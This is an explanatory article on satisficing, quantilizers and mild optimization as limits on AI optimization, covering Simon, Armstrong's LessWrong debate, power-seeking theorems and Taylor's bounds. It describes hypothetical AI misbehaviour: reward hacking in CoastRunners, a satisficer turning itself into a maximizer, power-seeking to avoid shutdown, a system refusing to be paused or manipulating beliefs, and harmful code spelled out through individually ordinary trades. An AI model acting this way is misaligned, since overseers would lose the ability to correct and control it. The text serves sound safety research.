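# Satisficing, Quantilizers and Mild Optimization as Safety Limits on AI

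## What satisficing means and how it became a proposal for safer AI

Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1950s to describe how people and firms make decisions. AI safety researchers later took it up because the goals that designers give to AI systems are usually somewhat wrong, and a powerful system that pursued a slightly wrong goal as far as it could might do great harm. These researchers look for ways to build systems that pursue a goal only up to a point, which they call mild optimization, or sometimes soft optimization. Satisficing was an early candidate, but its flaws led to other designs, including the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best of a set of trusted actions.

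### Simon's reason: search is costly

Simon was writing against a picture of the rational chooser that economists still use as a benchmark. In that picture every possible outcome has a utility, a number for how much the chooser values it. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

The sum runs over the outcomes s that action a might have. An action with a 90 percent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10 percent chance of an outcome worth 0 has an expected utility of 9. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility is a maximizer.

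Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), pointed out that this requires the chooser to put a value on every outcome, rank all of them consistently and attach a probability to each. He saw no evidence that people carry out such computations in situations of any complexity. He proposed a simpler procedure in which the chooser searches only until an option reaches an aspiration level, the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory.

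In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price. The seller must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, and takes the first acceptable one. The acceptable price, or aspiration level, tends to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. In an appendix, Simon worked out that a perfectly rational seller would set each day's lowest acceptable price equal to the amount they could expect to get by waiting. Applying this rule requires almost complete knowledge of the probabilities of all future offers. An ordinary seller starts high and adjusts the price as offers come in.

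Chess shows how much this can reduce the search. Simon estimated from two middle-game positions that the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, allowed about 10²⁴ legal variations. A player who looked only for a clearly won position, and stopped on finding one, could examine fewer than 100. The word "satisfice", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", appeared a year later in Simon's "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment" (1956), which shifted the focus from the chooser's limits to its environment.

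In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) reviewed more than sixty years of research and found that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when the chooser knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities. It can do better when nobody can know them, or when there are too many to compute. On this account, a machine with full information and unlimited computing power would have no reason to satisfice.

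### The safety reason: the goal may be wrong

The safety argument applies to that machine too. Designers can rarely write down what they want, their true utility, in a form that a computer can use, so they give the system a proxy, a measurable goal or reward that approximates it. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure hard. In a standard example, an AI agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners was rewarded for collecting checkpoints along the course, and it learned to circle endlessly collecting them instead of finishing the race.

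*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses mathematical results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka to explain when optimizing hard for a proxy score becomes harmful. The proxy score is treated as the true utility plus an error, so a very high score can come from high true utility, a large error, or some of both. The mix depends on which of the two takes extreme values more often. If the true utility does, hard optimization remains useful. If the error does, further optimization first becomes useless and then harmful, and in the worst case the true utility falls without bound. More computing power makes the harmful case worse, because a stronger search gets closer to the extreme.

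The theorems cover particular families of probability distributions, so they do not establish which case holds for a given AI system. Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose systems, since the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves out. Checking this would require the true utility in mathematical form, which the designers lack. They conclude that developers should limit optimization on principle, for instance by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin. They discuss training, where the optimizer selects a model, but the reasoning also applies to an agent that selects a plan. However, if nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, nobody can measure a margin from it, so the argument gives a reason to stop somewhere but no threshold.

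### Three rules under one name

"Satisficing" covers at least three different rules, and Simon's 1955 paper contains a version of each. The differences between them matter a great deal for a powerful AI, though they hardly matter for a human seller or chess player.

Satisficing can mean a stopping rule in which an agent examines options one at a time and takes the first that is adequate. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) builds on a learning algorithm of this type by Takahashi and colleagues, in which an agent tries out several actions with unknown rewards and stops exploring once it finds one that exceeds its aspiration level. Such an agent can judge its own performance by how far its rewards fall short of that level. The usual measure, the shortfall from the best possible action, requires knowledge that the agent does not have.

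The result of a stopping rule depends on the order of the search. In the house sale, outside events determine that order. A chess player who finds a forced mate also plays it without looking for another, but Simon conceded that no theory predicts which mate the player will find first. That unpredictability is dangerous in an AI. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes a system ordered to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9 percent chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible. That plan may well meet the requirement, which would end the search. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed satisficing agents in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*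 and, as Taylor and colleagues note, acknowledged this flaw.

Satisficers may also be cautious only part of the time. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) cites foraging studies in which animals that expected to get less food than they needed tended to choose variable food sources, while those that expected more than enough preferred reliable ones. An artificial agent that behaved the same way would gamble whenever it was short of its target.

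A second rule caps the utility function, so that outcomes beyond a certain point add no further value. Simon's version gave satisfactory outcomes a value of 1 and all others 0. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) contains the same function in a form that a computer can check: u(x) = 1 if x is above the reference point x₀, and 0 otherwise. Simon paired this function with a search for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, such as a forced mate in chess. Once the chooser finds one, more information cannot improve the choice, and the search can end. Outside games, almost every plan has some chance of failure, so an agent that maximizes the expected value of a capped function almost always has something left to gain.

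The remaining rule puts the threshold on expected utility and lets the agent carry out any policy, meaning any complete plan of what to do in each situation, that reaches it. Simon described something close to this with an example from linear programming, a method for planning under constraints. A planner can add a minimum pay-off to the list of constraints and accept any plan that meets them all, instead of looking for the plan with the highest pay-off.

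### One pink car

*Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the problems with the cap and the expected-utility threshold with an example. Someone asks a powerful AI to paint one car pink.

Suppose the designers have capped the agent's utility at 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but the cap does not limit the agent's effort to make sure of the first. Expected utility now equals the probability that at least one car is pink, so a maximizer prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance to one with a 0.999 chance. To gain that extra 0.0009, the agent will use any resources its utility function does not count, for example to guard the car or fill a warehouse with pink spares. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars raised the probability a little further, that would be the best plan of all. Arbital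 states the condition more generally: if for every result there is a slightly better one that takes one more erg of energy (a very small unit), the agent will use up all the energy there is.

Now suppose the agent may adopt any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. Buying a can of paint and painting the car passes, so this rule allows a modest plan, which maximizing under the cap does not. A policy with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes, however extreme its methods, and so may a policy in which the agent rewrites itself as a maximizer. The threshold does not rank the policies that meet it, so the result depends on how the agent picks among them. At many points in a system's reasoning, taking the highest-ranked option would be as easy as taking a random good one. The threshold permits the extreme plans, which are the most likely to make the proxy diverge from the true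 utility.

### Mild optimization and low impact

The designers wanted a system that paints the car and stops. Arbital defines mild optimization by this behavior, in which the system paints one car pink and does not go on to "max out the twentieth decimal place" of its score. The definition does not specify which rule would produce this behavior. A threshold on expected utility allows it but does not guarantee it.

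Mild optimization is easy to confuse with low impact, another safety property that researchers have tried to define. A low-impact system tries to keep its side effects small, but it may try extremely hard to do so. The impact measure it minimizes is also a proxy with its own errors. Taylor and colleagues discuss a measure by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein that compares the predicted state of the world if the system acts with the predicted state if it follows a default policy. A system that builds a house under this measure could improve its score by keeping the owner out, because years of someone living there would count as an impact. They also describe a system that devotes all its resources to keeping bystanders from noticing it.

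A system can have one of these properties without the other. A mild optimizer might adopt a plan with enormous side effects because the plan took little effort to find. Arbital therefore recommends combining a small, clearly achievable goal with a penalty on impact, and pursuing both mildly. Mildness would protect the impact measure in particular, because a system satisfied with fairly low impact is less likely to find and exploit a subtle flaw in the measure than one trying to reach zero.

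### What MIRI asked for in 2016

Taylor and colleagues made mild optimization one of eight research topics in the MIRI agenda. Some of the topics concern stating goals more accurately, while others, including mild optimization, concern building systems that avoid serious harm even when the goal is wrong. The question was how to design systems and objectives that "don't optimize more than they have to", with plans only clever enough to achieve the goal pretty well. A solution had to work for systems far more capable than those of 2016, so it could not rely on the system failing to think of a particular strategy. Many systems at the time were mild optimizers only because they were weak, and they would become less mild as they improved.

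Mild optimization had a few precedents. Engineers already used early stopping, which halts training before a model fits its training data too closely. Game developers limited how many moves ahead a chess program could search, so that human players would enjoy the game. Taylor and colleagues interpret the search limit as a workable substitute for an objective that is hard to specify, "challenge the player, but not too much." The safety argument applies the same reasoning to systems where mistakes could do serious harm.

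The agenda proposed penalizing displays of intelligence beyond what a task needs, in a way that would make the system finish quickly and waste little instead of merely acting stupid. But it was unclear how to measure optimization at all, and Taylor and colleagues knew of no attempt to penalize an excess of it. They also suggested Atari-style games with deliberate glitches, where researchers could compare methods by whether a system scored well without exploiting the glitches. They proposed extending quantilizers to cases where a trusted set of actions is hard to specify, and removing the incentives that lead a system to modify itself or move its computation elsewhere. Developers might then be able to tune a system's abilities until it could reach only good-enough results, without worrying that it would acquire more resources and start maximizing.

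Arbital places the main difficulty in that last area and is pessimistic about studying it by experiment. The easiest way for a system to complete its task might be to build a second system that optimizes harder. Toy problems seem unable to reproduce this faithfully, so the entry recommends theoretical analysis of idealized agents with unlimited computing power. The glitch games would test whether a system leaves loopholes alone, but not whether it would build another optimizer.

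## Why a satisficing agent may build or become a maximizer

An agent that only has to reach a threshold of expected utility can paint one car pink and stop, but it can also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (October 2011) that this would be an easy way for an agent able to rewrite itself to meet its target. The argument appeared on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, where commenters supplied its best example and most of the objections to it.

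### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong's satisficer has a threshold for expected utility. If its utility is the number of paperclips it makes and its target is 9, being 90 percent sure that it has made ten is enough.

The argument starts from an inequality:

E(U | a maximizer of U exists) ≥ E(U | a satisficer of U exists)

A satisficer sometimes takes an action with less expected utility than the one a maximizer would choose, so it can match the maximizer but never do better. This comparison assumes that the two agents have the same knowledge and abilities. It also uses U, the proxy, so a maximizer can score higher while doing great harm to the true utility.

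The next premise is that a self-improving agent can easily become a maximizer. Suppose the satisficer has a complicated plan that would reach its threshold. It would be easier for it to turn itself into a maximizer, which would then carry out that plan or a better one. Armstrong concludes that designers should treat satisficers as about as dangerous as maximizers, unless they have programmed very good criteria that ban every variant of this move.

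He allows one exception, when other agents penalize maximizers. If people would shut down any maximizer they found, the rewrite could lower expected utility. A commenter similarly argued that an attempt to take over the world would arouse opposition, so a satisficer might do better with modest demands. This protection lasts only while other agents can detect a maximizer and act against it.

The inequality shows that a satisficer is permitted to become a maximizer, because if an ordinary plan reaches the threshold, becoming a maximizer normally reaches it too. To show that this is likely, one must also assume that the agent tends to find or prefer easy plans, which is not part of the definition of a satisficer. The agent has to become a maximizer only when it cannot reach its threshold by remaining a satisficer.

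### A game show that forces the change

A commenter, BruceyB, described a case in which a satisficer must become a maximizer. Sally the Satisficer, whose target is an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns down the offer.

Before the toss, Sally predicts her own behavior. As a satisficer, she will accept the 9 because it meets her target, so her expected total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. A maximizer would refuse the 9 and take the 10, for an expected total of ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally rewrites herself as a maximizer because only the maximizer's expected total meets her target.

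Even if she chose between 9 and 10 at random instead of taking the first adequate offer, she would expect only 8.75, which is still too little. But if her target were 8.5 or lower, she could stay as she was.

Armstrong's argument also depends on Sally judging each offer separately when it arrives. An agent that chose a complete strategy before the toss would plan to refuse the 9 and would not need to rewrite itself. Armstrong accepted this and concluded that such an agent already behaves like a maximizer in many situations. If it could not work out every strategy in advance, it might still rewrite itself as a precaution. Another commenter answered that an agent choosing whole strategies stays closer to the original idea, because it still picks among adequate options in its usual way whenever several strategies are good enough. Sally could also solve her problem with a narrower change than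 Armstrong's argument suggests, since a binding commitment to refuse the first prize would raise her expected total to 9 without affecting her other decisions.

### Objections from the thread

Several commenters asked why a satisficer already above its threshold would change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would itself meet the threshold, whereas remaining a satisficer may not, since an agent content to stay as it is forever would never get anything done. This explains why the agent must do something, but not why it must rewrite itself, because it is indifferent between a rewrite and an ordinary plan that also meets the threshold. Requiring that expected utility never fall below the threshold again does not help either. As one reply noted, the agent could blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, since its estimate could not fall without new information.

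Other critics wanted the limit inside the utility function. They contrasted two formulas:

min(E[paperclips], 9) and E[min(paperclips, 9)]

A gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, and otherwise none, yields 10 paperclips on average. It therefore passes Armstrong's threshold, even though it will almost certainly produce nothing. The other formula caps each outcome at 9 before averaging, which makes the gamble nearly worthless. An agent using this formula would prefer nine paperclips for certain and would have no reason to become an uncapped maximizer. Armstrong replied that this agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function. Like the agent with the pink car, it would keep trying to make success more certain. He and his main critic ended up agreeing about how both designs behave and disagreeing only about which should be called a satisficer.

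One commenter proposed an agent with several targets, because maximizing one quantity could ruin its chances of meeting the target for another. Armstrong thought this reduced to the single-target case, because an agent that wants E(U₁) > N₁ and E(U₂) > N₂ could satisfice the expected value of min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂). But the two designs are not equivalent. Suppose a coin toss decides which quantity ends up 3 above its target and which ends up 1 below. Each quantity is then 1 above its target on average, but the minimum is always −1, so Armstrong's version would reject a plan that meets both of the original targets.

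The lasting objection is that the definition of a satisficer leaves open which adequate action the agent takes. Armstrong came to regard this as the more serious problem. In 2015 he described an agent that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent might only press the button, or it might first become a maximizer of paperclips or of something unrelated, or write an enormous Harry Potter story, since it would still press the button in each case. On this account, a satisficer has no particular preference for becoming a maximizer, but its designers have to add any restraint they want it to show.

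Whether satisficers are likely to become maximizers because the change is easy is partly an empirical question. Jemal Young (2026), in *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, pointed out that the models of the time stopped when they had finished a task and did not seem to reason about removing the last uncertainty over whether they had succeeded. Young took this as evidence against the idea that models would become maximizers to reduce uncertainty. One respondent argued that the models stopped because their capabilities were limited, for example by trouble with long contexts, and predicted that more capable models with the same values would maximize. Neither reported an experiment. A model that ends a conversation also has not faced the choice Armstrong described, in which rewriting itself is the easiest way to succeed.

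### Consistent but not stable

Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A rule is reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it approves of continuing to do so. It is reflectively stable if the agent also prefers it to the alternatives when it could change the rule or build a successor. A satisficer is willing to build another satisficer, but it may be just as willing to build a maximizer.

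Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) explains why a satisficer can accept every choice a maximizer makes, but not the reverse. Let g be a step function that equals 0 below the satisficer's threshold and 1 above it. If a maximizer picks plan a over plan b because E(U | a) > E(U | b), then g(E(U | a)) ≥ g(E(U | b)), so a satisficer can accept the same choice. The second inequality is not strict because two plans can score the same under g even when one has higher expected utility. In that case, a satisficer may choose either plan, but a maximizer must choose the one with higher expected utility.

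Armstrong's *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, from the same year, goes further than Arbital and denies that satisficers are even reflectively consistent, because in some situations, such as the game show, they prefer to become maximizers. Armstrong's position fits an agent like Sally, who judges each offer as it comes and cannot approve of her own rule. Arbital's fits a satisficer that selects whole policies, which can approve of its own rule but, like Sally, has no reason to reject a maximizer.

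Forbidding self-modification would not be enough, because the agent could build a separate maximizer without changing its own code. Arbital compares this to a very intelligent person who wants to finish a job without unreasonable effort and ends up building an AI to do it. A ban on creating new optimizers would need to define where optimization begins, since even a thermostat forces part of the world toward a particular state. According to Arbital, a satisficer could be trusted to stay mild only if it did all of its thinking with fixed, known algorithms and built nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator. A better definition of mildness would count the optimization done by anything the agent creates, while still letting it build a successor as mild as itself. The entry describes quantilizers as progress because they are not indifferent between their own rule and a maximizer's.

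### Satisficers that seek power without changing

A satisficer that never rewrites itself may still be dangerous. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved that many decision rules favor outcomes that an agent can reach only by staying active and keeping its options open, which is roughly what they mean by seeking power. These rules are all retargetable, meaning that changing a parameter, such as the utility function, redirects the agent from one outcome to another.

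Their satisficer picks uniformly at random among all the options whose expected utility is at least t. An option here is a lottery over final outcomes. If C is the set of all options and X is part of it, the probability of a choice from X is

P(X) = (number of options in X with expected utility ≥ t) / (number of options in C with expected utility ≥ t)

The theorem compares a set of options A with a larger set B that contains n copies of A. Each copy is made by swapping the labels of outcomes in a way that leaves the full set of options C unchanged. Any utility function can be reordered so that it assigns the same values to different outcomes. Among all these reordered versions, those that make the agent more likely to choose from B than from A are at least n times as numerous as those that do the opposite.

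The paper's small example uses Pac-Man with three final outcomes. The player runs into a ghost and dies at once, survives and reaches a cherry, or survives and reaches an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. A maximizer survives under four of them and dies under the two that give the ghost 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. It always survives under the two assignments that give the ghost 0, and survives half the time under the other four. Averaged over all six, it survives two-thirds of the time, exactly as often as the maximizer. Changing the threshold would not alter that average as long as some outcome still passed, because a rule based only on utilities chooses each outcome equally often across the six assignments, and the player survives in two of the three outcomes.

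Pac-Man's survival is harmless, but the same counting applies to an AI that can reach most of its possible outcomes only if it avoids being switched off. If the outcomes that require power outnumber the others by a thousand to one, n can be about a thousand. Lowering the threshold makes the agent less particular about which outcome it gets, but it doesn't add outcomes that need little power.

The theorem also covers a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution, which gives every option equal probability. In the Pac-Man example, a quantilizer that draws from the best two-thirds of the three outcomes behaves exactly like the satisficer with a threshold of 3. Drawing at random from the best options therefore provides no protection from power-seeking when the options include everything the agent could bring about. Protection has to come from a base distribution that favors ordinary behavior,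 which breaks the symmetry the theorem needs.

The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to real systems. The agent must choose among final outcomes and be able to bring them about. Turner and Tadepalli contrast turning a steering wheel at random, which soon ends in a crash, with driving to a randomly chosen destination, which takes competent driving throughout. The theorem also gives equal weight to every reordering of a utility function, though designers do not choose an agent's goals at random. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such theorems fail to establish the tendency toward power that arguments for existential risk from AI require. Still, lowering a satisficer's threshold does not by itself remove whatever tendency the set of options creates, and this narrower conclusion is harder to avoid.

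### Adding an upper limit

Armstrong's 2017 fix is the doubly bounded satisficer, which accepts only policies with q ≤ E(U) ≤ r. (This q is unrelated to the fraction q of a quantilizer.) If a maximizer of U would push expected utility above r, the agent can no longer accept becoming one. The function g now rises and then falls, so a higher expected utility no longer guarantees an equal or better score. A commenter on Armstrong's original post suggested something similar, an agent that values an expected number of paperclips between 8 and 11 and nothing outside that range.

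Armstrong says only that the design does not turn into a maximizer directly, and that it has no direct use. An agent could still release a maximizer indirectly. With bounds of 9 and 11, it could set up a one in 100,000 chance of releasing one that would make a million paperclips, for an average of 10. The ceiling can also give the agent a new reason to interfere with people. If U counts everyone's paperclips and other people are about to make too many, the agent has to stop them to get back into its range. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also applies to this design, since they extend it to every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options.

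### Aspiration-based agents

SatisfIA, a research project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, drops the assumption that more is better. It gives its agents aspirations, which are acceptable ranges for measurable quantities. For example, an agent managing the climate might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, instead of maximizing some function of warming and GDP.

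Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give a procedure for meeting such goals on average. The simplest case has one quantity and one target value. Suppose an agent should make 10 paperclips on average and could make anything from 0 to 20. For each action, it works out the lowest and highest average totals that would still be possible afterwards. Then it freely picks a candidate action. If that action leaves a range of 12 to 20, the closest it can come to 10 is 12, so the agent also picks a counterweight, say an action with a range of 0 to 4. It takes the candidate with probability 0.75 and the counterweight with probability 0.25:

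0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10

The agent draws one of the two actions, adopts 12 or 4 as its new target, and repeats the procedure at the next step. The same principle applies to several quantities, with multidimensional shapes replacing the ranges. Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals fall within the aspiration if it was attainable at the start. The proof requires a correct model of the world with finitely many states, none of which can recur.

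The guarantee covers only averages, and an average of one degree of warming could come from a coin toss between severe cooling and severe heating. Dima and colleagues therefore use the freedom in choosing candidate actions to add other criteria, such as low variance in the total, closeness to a default policy learned from people, and avoiding positions from which the agent could throw its surroundings into disorder. They advise against optimizing any of these criteria outright, and would have the agent merely favor actions that score well on them. These additions also matter for Turner and Tadepalli's result, because an agent that favors a default policy no longer chooses by expected utility alone.

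The procedure can even move an agent away from maximizing. If the acceptable range initially extends up to the highest attainable value, the agent starts out as a satisficer. Its aspirations can shrink as it passes them from step to step, and later ranges may then exclude the maximum. This happens inside a fixed algorithm, however, which does not stop the agent from causing maximization elsewhere. Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, insist that developers hard-code the decision rule so that training cannot replace it. They acknowledge that an agent might still outsource maximization to others, but they leave a rule against this outside the project's scope for now, so Armstrong's original problem remains open. Learned versions are also at an early stage. Dumas and Heitzig (2023), in *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, found promising results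 in simple environments where the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options, and weaker results beyond those environments.

Heitzig's recent work moves partway back toward maximizing. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describes a system that estimates how well people could attain a wide range of possible goals, without guessing which goals they have. A person who is certain to attain whichever of eight goals they choose has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. The system combines these scores in a way that favors the least powerful people, then maximizes the total softly, making actions expected to give people more power more probable but none certain. This fits poorly with SatisfIA's earlier working hypothesis that an AI should not maximize any function of the state of the world. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human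 Power* (2025), an earlier paper on the same approach, warns that such a system might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused when this would increase its measure of human power. The paper leaves open whether such behavior would be undesirable and calls for independent attempts to break the design. If the measure is wrong, refusing a pause would take away the chance to correct it.

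## Quantilizers as a random choice among the best trusted actions

The definition of a satisficer doesn't specify which adequate action the agent takes. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent called a quantilizer that chooses actions at random, with odds that depend on how ordinary each action is. Taylor wrote up the idea for a workshop at AAAI-16, a 2016 AI conference.

### How a quantilizer chooses

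The designers start with a base distribution, written γ, which is a probability distribution over actions that they trust to be fairly safe on average. In MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's work, the suggested example is a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. The agent ranks the actions by expected proxy utility. It works down from the top until the actions it has covered make up a fraction q of the total probability in γ, and then draws one of them at random. Within this top fraction the actions keep their relative odds, so an action that a person would take twice as often as another remains twice as likely:

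P(a) = γ(a) / q for actions in the top fraction, and 0 for all others

If the cut falls in the middle of a group of tied actions, that group shares whatever probability is left.

With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. A 0.5-quantilizer picks from the better half of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer from the best 1 percent. As q approaches 0, the agent becomes a maximizer over all actions with nonzero probability under γ.

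The simplest way to build a quantilizer is to draw many actions from γ, score them, keep the best fraction q and pick one of those at random. If q is one in a million, this takes millions of draws, so the agent would have to search for good actions directly. One proposal for that case trains two systems against each other. The first proposes actions, and the second bets, at set odds, on whether each action came from the first system or from γ. If the first system proposed some action far more often than γ would, the second could profit by betting that the action came from the first.

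MIRI illustrates the benefit with a system that has to reduce cancer rates and could do so by spreading another fatal disease. People would almost never try this, so the plan has a tiny probability under γ, and the quantilizer can raise that probability only by a limited factor. A γ that assigned equal probability to all possible plans would not protect against power-seeking, as Turner and Tadepalli's theorem showed.

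### The guarantee and why no other rule beats it

The formula above implies a density cap. No action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it is under γ:

P(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, such as the amount by which an action is worse than doing nothing. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ P(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

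The expected cost of a q-quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution, or 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. The proof uses no facts about c, so the designers don't need to know which actions are harmful, only that the average harm under γ is small enough to tolerate when multiplied by 1/q.

Taylor also proved that no other policy with this guarantee has a higher expected proxy utility. If a policy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as γ does, and only that action were costly, the policy's expected cost would be more than 1/q times that of γ, which breaks the guarantee. Any policy that keeps the guarantee for every possible cost function must therefore obey the density cap. The q-quantilizer gets the most expected proxy utility under the cap because it gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next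 best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

The requirement covers every possible cost function, including very strange ones. Designers who knew something about which actions were harmful could do better by using that knowledge.

### An example with 1,000 plans

Suppose γ contains 1,000 equally likely plans with proxy scores from 1 to 1,000. The plan with the highest score does 1,000 units of harm and the others do none. A 0.1-quantilizer picks one of the best 100 plans at random, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the harmful one, and its expected harm is 10 units.

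| Rule | Plans in the draw | Expected harm | Average proxy score | Score minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (q = 1) | 1,000 | 1 | 500.5 | 499.5 |
| q = 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 950.5 | 940.5 |
| q = 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 995.5 | 895.5 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

In each case, the expected harm is exactly 1/q times that of the base distribution, so the bound can't be tightened without further assumptions. Lowering q from 1 to 0.1 raises the average score by 450 points and the expected harm by 9 units. Lowering it further to 0.01 raises the score by only 45 more points and the expected harm by another 90 units.

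The bound is a worst case. If the harmful plan ranked 500th instead of first, neither quantilizer would ever pick it.

### An adversary who places the errors

Taylor's second derivation of the same rule starts from Goodhart's law. Let g be the proxy and f the true utility. The designers believe that the average absolute difference between g and f over ordinary actions, distributed according to γ, is at most k. They know nothing else about f, so they plan for the worst case, in which an adversary chooses where the proxy is wrong.

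The adversary gains nothing by making the proxy too low anywhere, so it spends the whole error on making bad actions look good. It does the most damage by putting the error on whichever action the agent has made likelier by the largest factor. Against a q-quantilizer that factor is 1/q, which gives

guaranteed true utility = (expected proxy utility) − k/q

A maximizer does badly here because it commits to a single action, and the adversary can put all of the error there. The best reply to the adversary is always a quantilizer for some value of q. If even the best quantilizer cannot guarantee more value than doing nothing, the agent should do nothing.

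In the example with 1,000 plans, k, the average error, is 1, and the last column of the table shows this guarantee. The best choice is a draw from about 45 plans, or q = 0.045, which guarantees a true utility of about 956. Designers could work this out without knowing which plan was harmful, but they would need the proxy scores and the correct value of k. If k were really 10, a draw from 45 plans could carry an expected harm of 222, and a draw from about 141 would be safer.

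Under Taylor's assumption, also removing the highest-scoring plans from the draw lowers the score without reducing the worst-case harm, even though the harmful plan in the example has the highest score. This is because the adversary can put the error on any plan that remains. Removing the top plans can be the best policy if the designers instead assume that the proxy deteriorates faster as the agent moves away from ordinary behavior.

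*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a later forum post, shows that the best policy depends on how the designers limit the error. A limit on the average error leads to a quantilizer. A limit on the average squared error leads to a bolder agent, which favors actions in proportion to how far their scores exceed a threshold. If the designers can limit the error on every action that γ might produce, the best policy is to maximize over those actions. Quantilizing makes sense when the error may be concentrated on a few actions and nobody knows which.

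Arbital points out a drawback of this pessimism. Because the adversary can make any outcome that is very improbable under the status quo very bad, the agent avoids steering toward a narrow set of outcomes, even excellent ones. If a good long-term future is very improbable under the status quo, a quantilizer would tend not to reach it.

### Repeated choices

The guarantee covers a single choice. When an agent quantilizes many choices separately, the factors can multiply.

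In Taylor's example, an agent plays two games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility, and the base distribution γ makes all numbers equally likely. An agent that quantilizes each game separately with q = 1/8 always names two numbers of at least 0.875. An agent that quantilizes the pair as one choice draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which also make up one-eighth of the possibilities. If harm occurs only when both numbers are at least 0.875, it occurs 1 time in 64 under the base distribution. It occurs every time with separate quantilizing, or 64 times the base rate, and 1 time in 8 with joint quantilizing, or 8 times the base rate.

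Ten separate choices at q = 0.1 could raise the expected harm by a factor of ten billion. The agent can keep the original tenfold limit by choosing a complete plan for all ten at once, but then it has little room to improve each choice. If it divided that limit evenly among ten independent choices, it could discard only about the worst fifth of the options each time.

Separate quantilizing is safe if the total harm is the sum of the harms from each choice. Each term, and therefore the total, is then at most 1/q times its base value. Taylor's example of how this assumption could fail is an AI that buys or sells one share every minute. Under γ, buying and selling each have a probability of one half, so no single trade can become more than twice as likely. A computer elsewhere records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. An AI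 that chose its trades to spell out the code of a dangerous AI would cause a disaster, though each trade looked normal. Random trading would almost never produce that sequence, so a joint quantilizer would be very unlikely to produce it. Taylor thought that separate quantilizing was usually harmless in practice, and looked for an assumption that would allow it while ruling out cases like this one.

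Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control (2018) handles long sequences by limiting how often the agent visits each state of its environment. It applies to a finite Markov decision process, a standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Kosoy assumes that harm takes the form of an unknown penalty attached to each state, which adds up over time. The agent then maximizes

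(average reward) − η × (largest visit ratio)

The visit ratio compares how often the agent is in a state with how often a trusted reference policy would be there, giving less weight to later visits. The number η is the designers' estimate of how much harm the reference policy might do on average. Under this rule, an action that is ordinary in itself can still incur a large penalty if it leads to a state the reference policy rarely reaches.

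Kosoy proved that if the weight on future steps shrinks at a constant rate, the agent can act on its current state alone. A computer can find the policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization in this setting. But the agent has to know how its environment works, and the method detects a harmful pattern only if the states record it. In the share-trading example, the states would have to include the contents of the file, which has 2^1,000,000 possible versions by the end.

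### Whether ordinary behavior is safe enough

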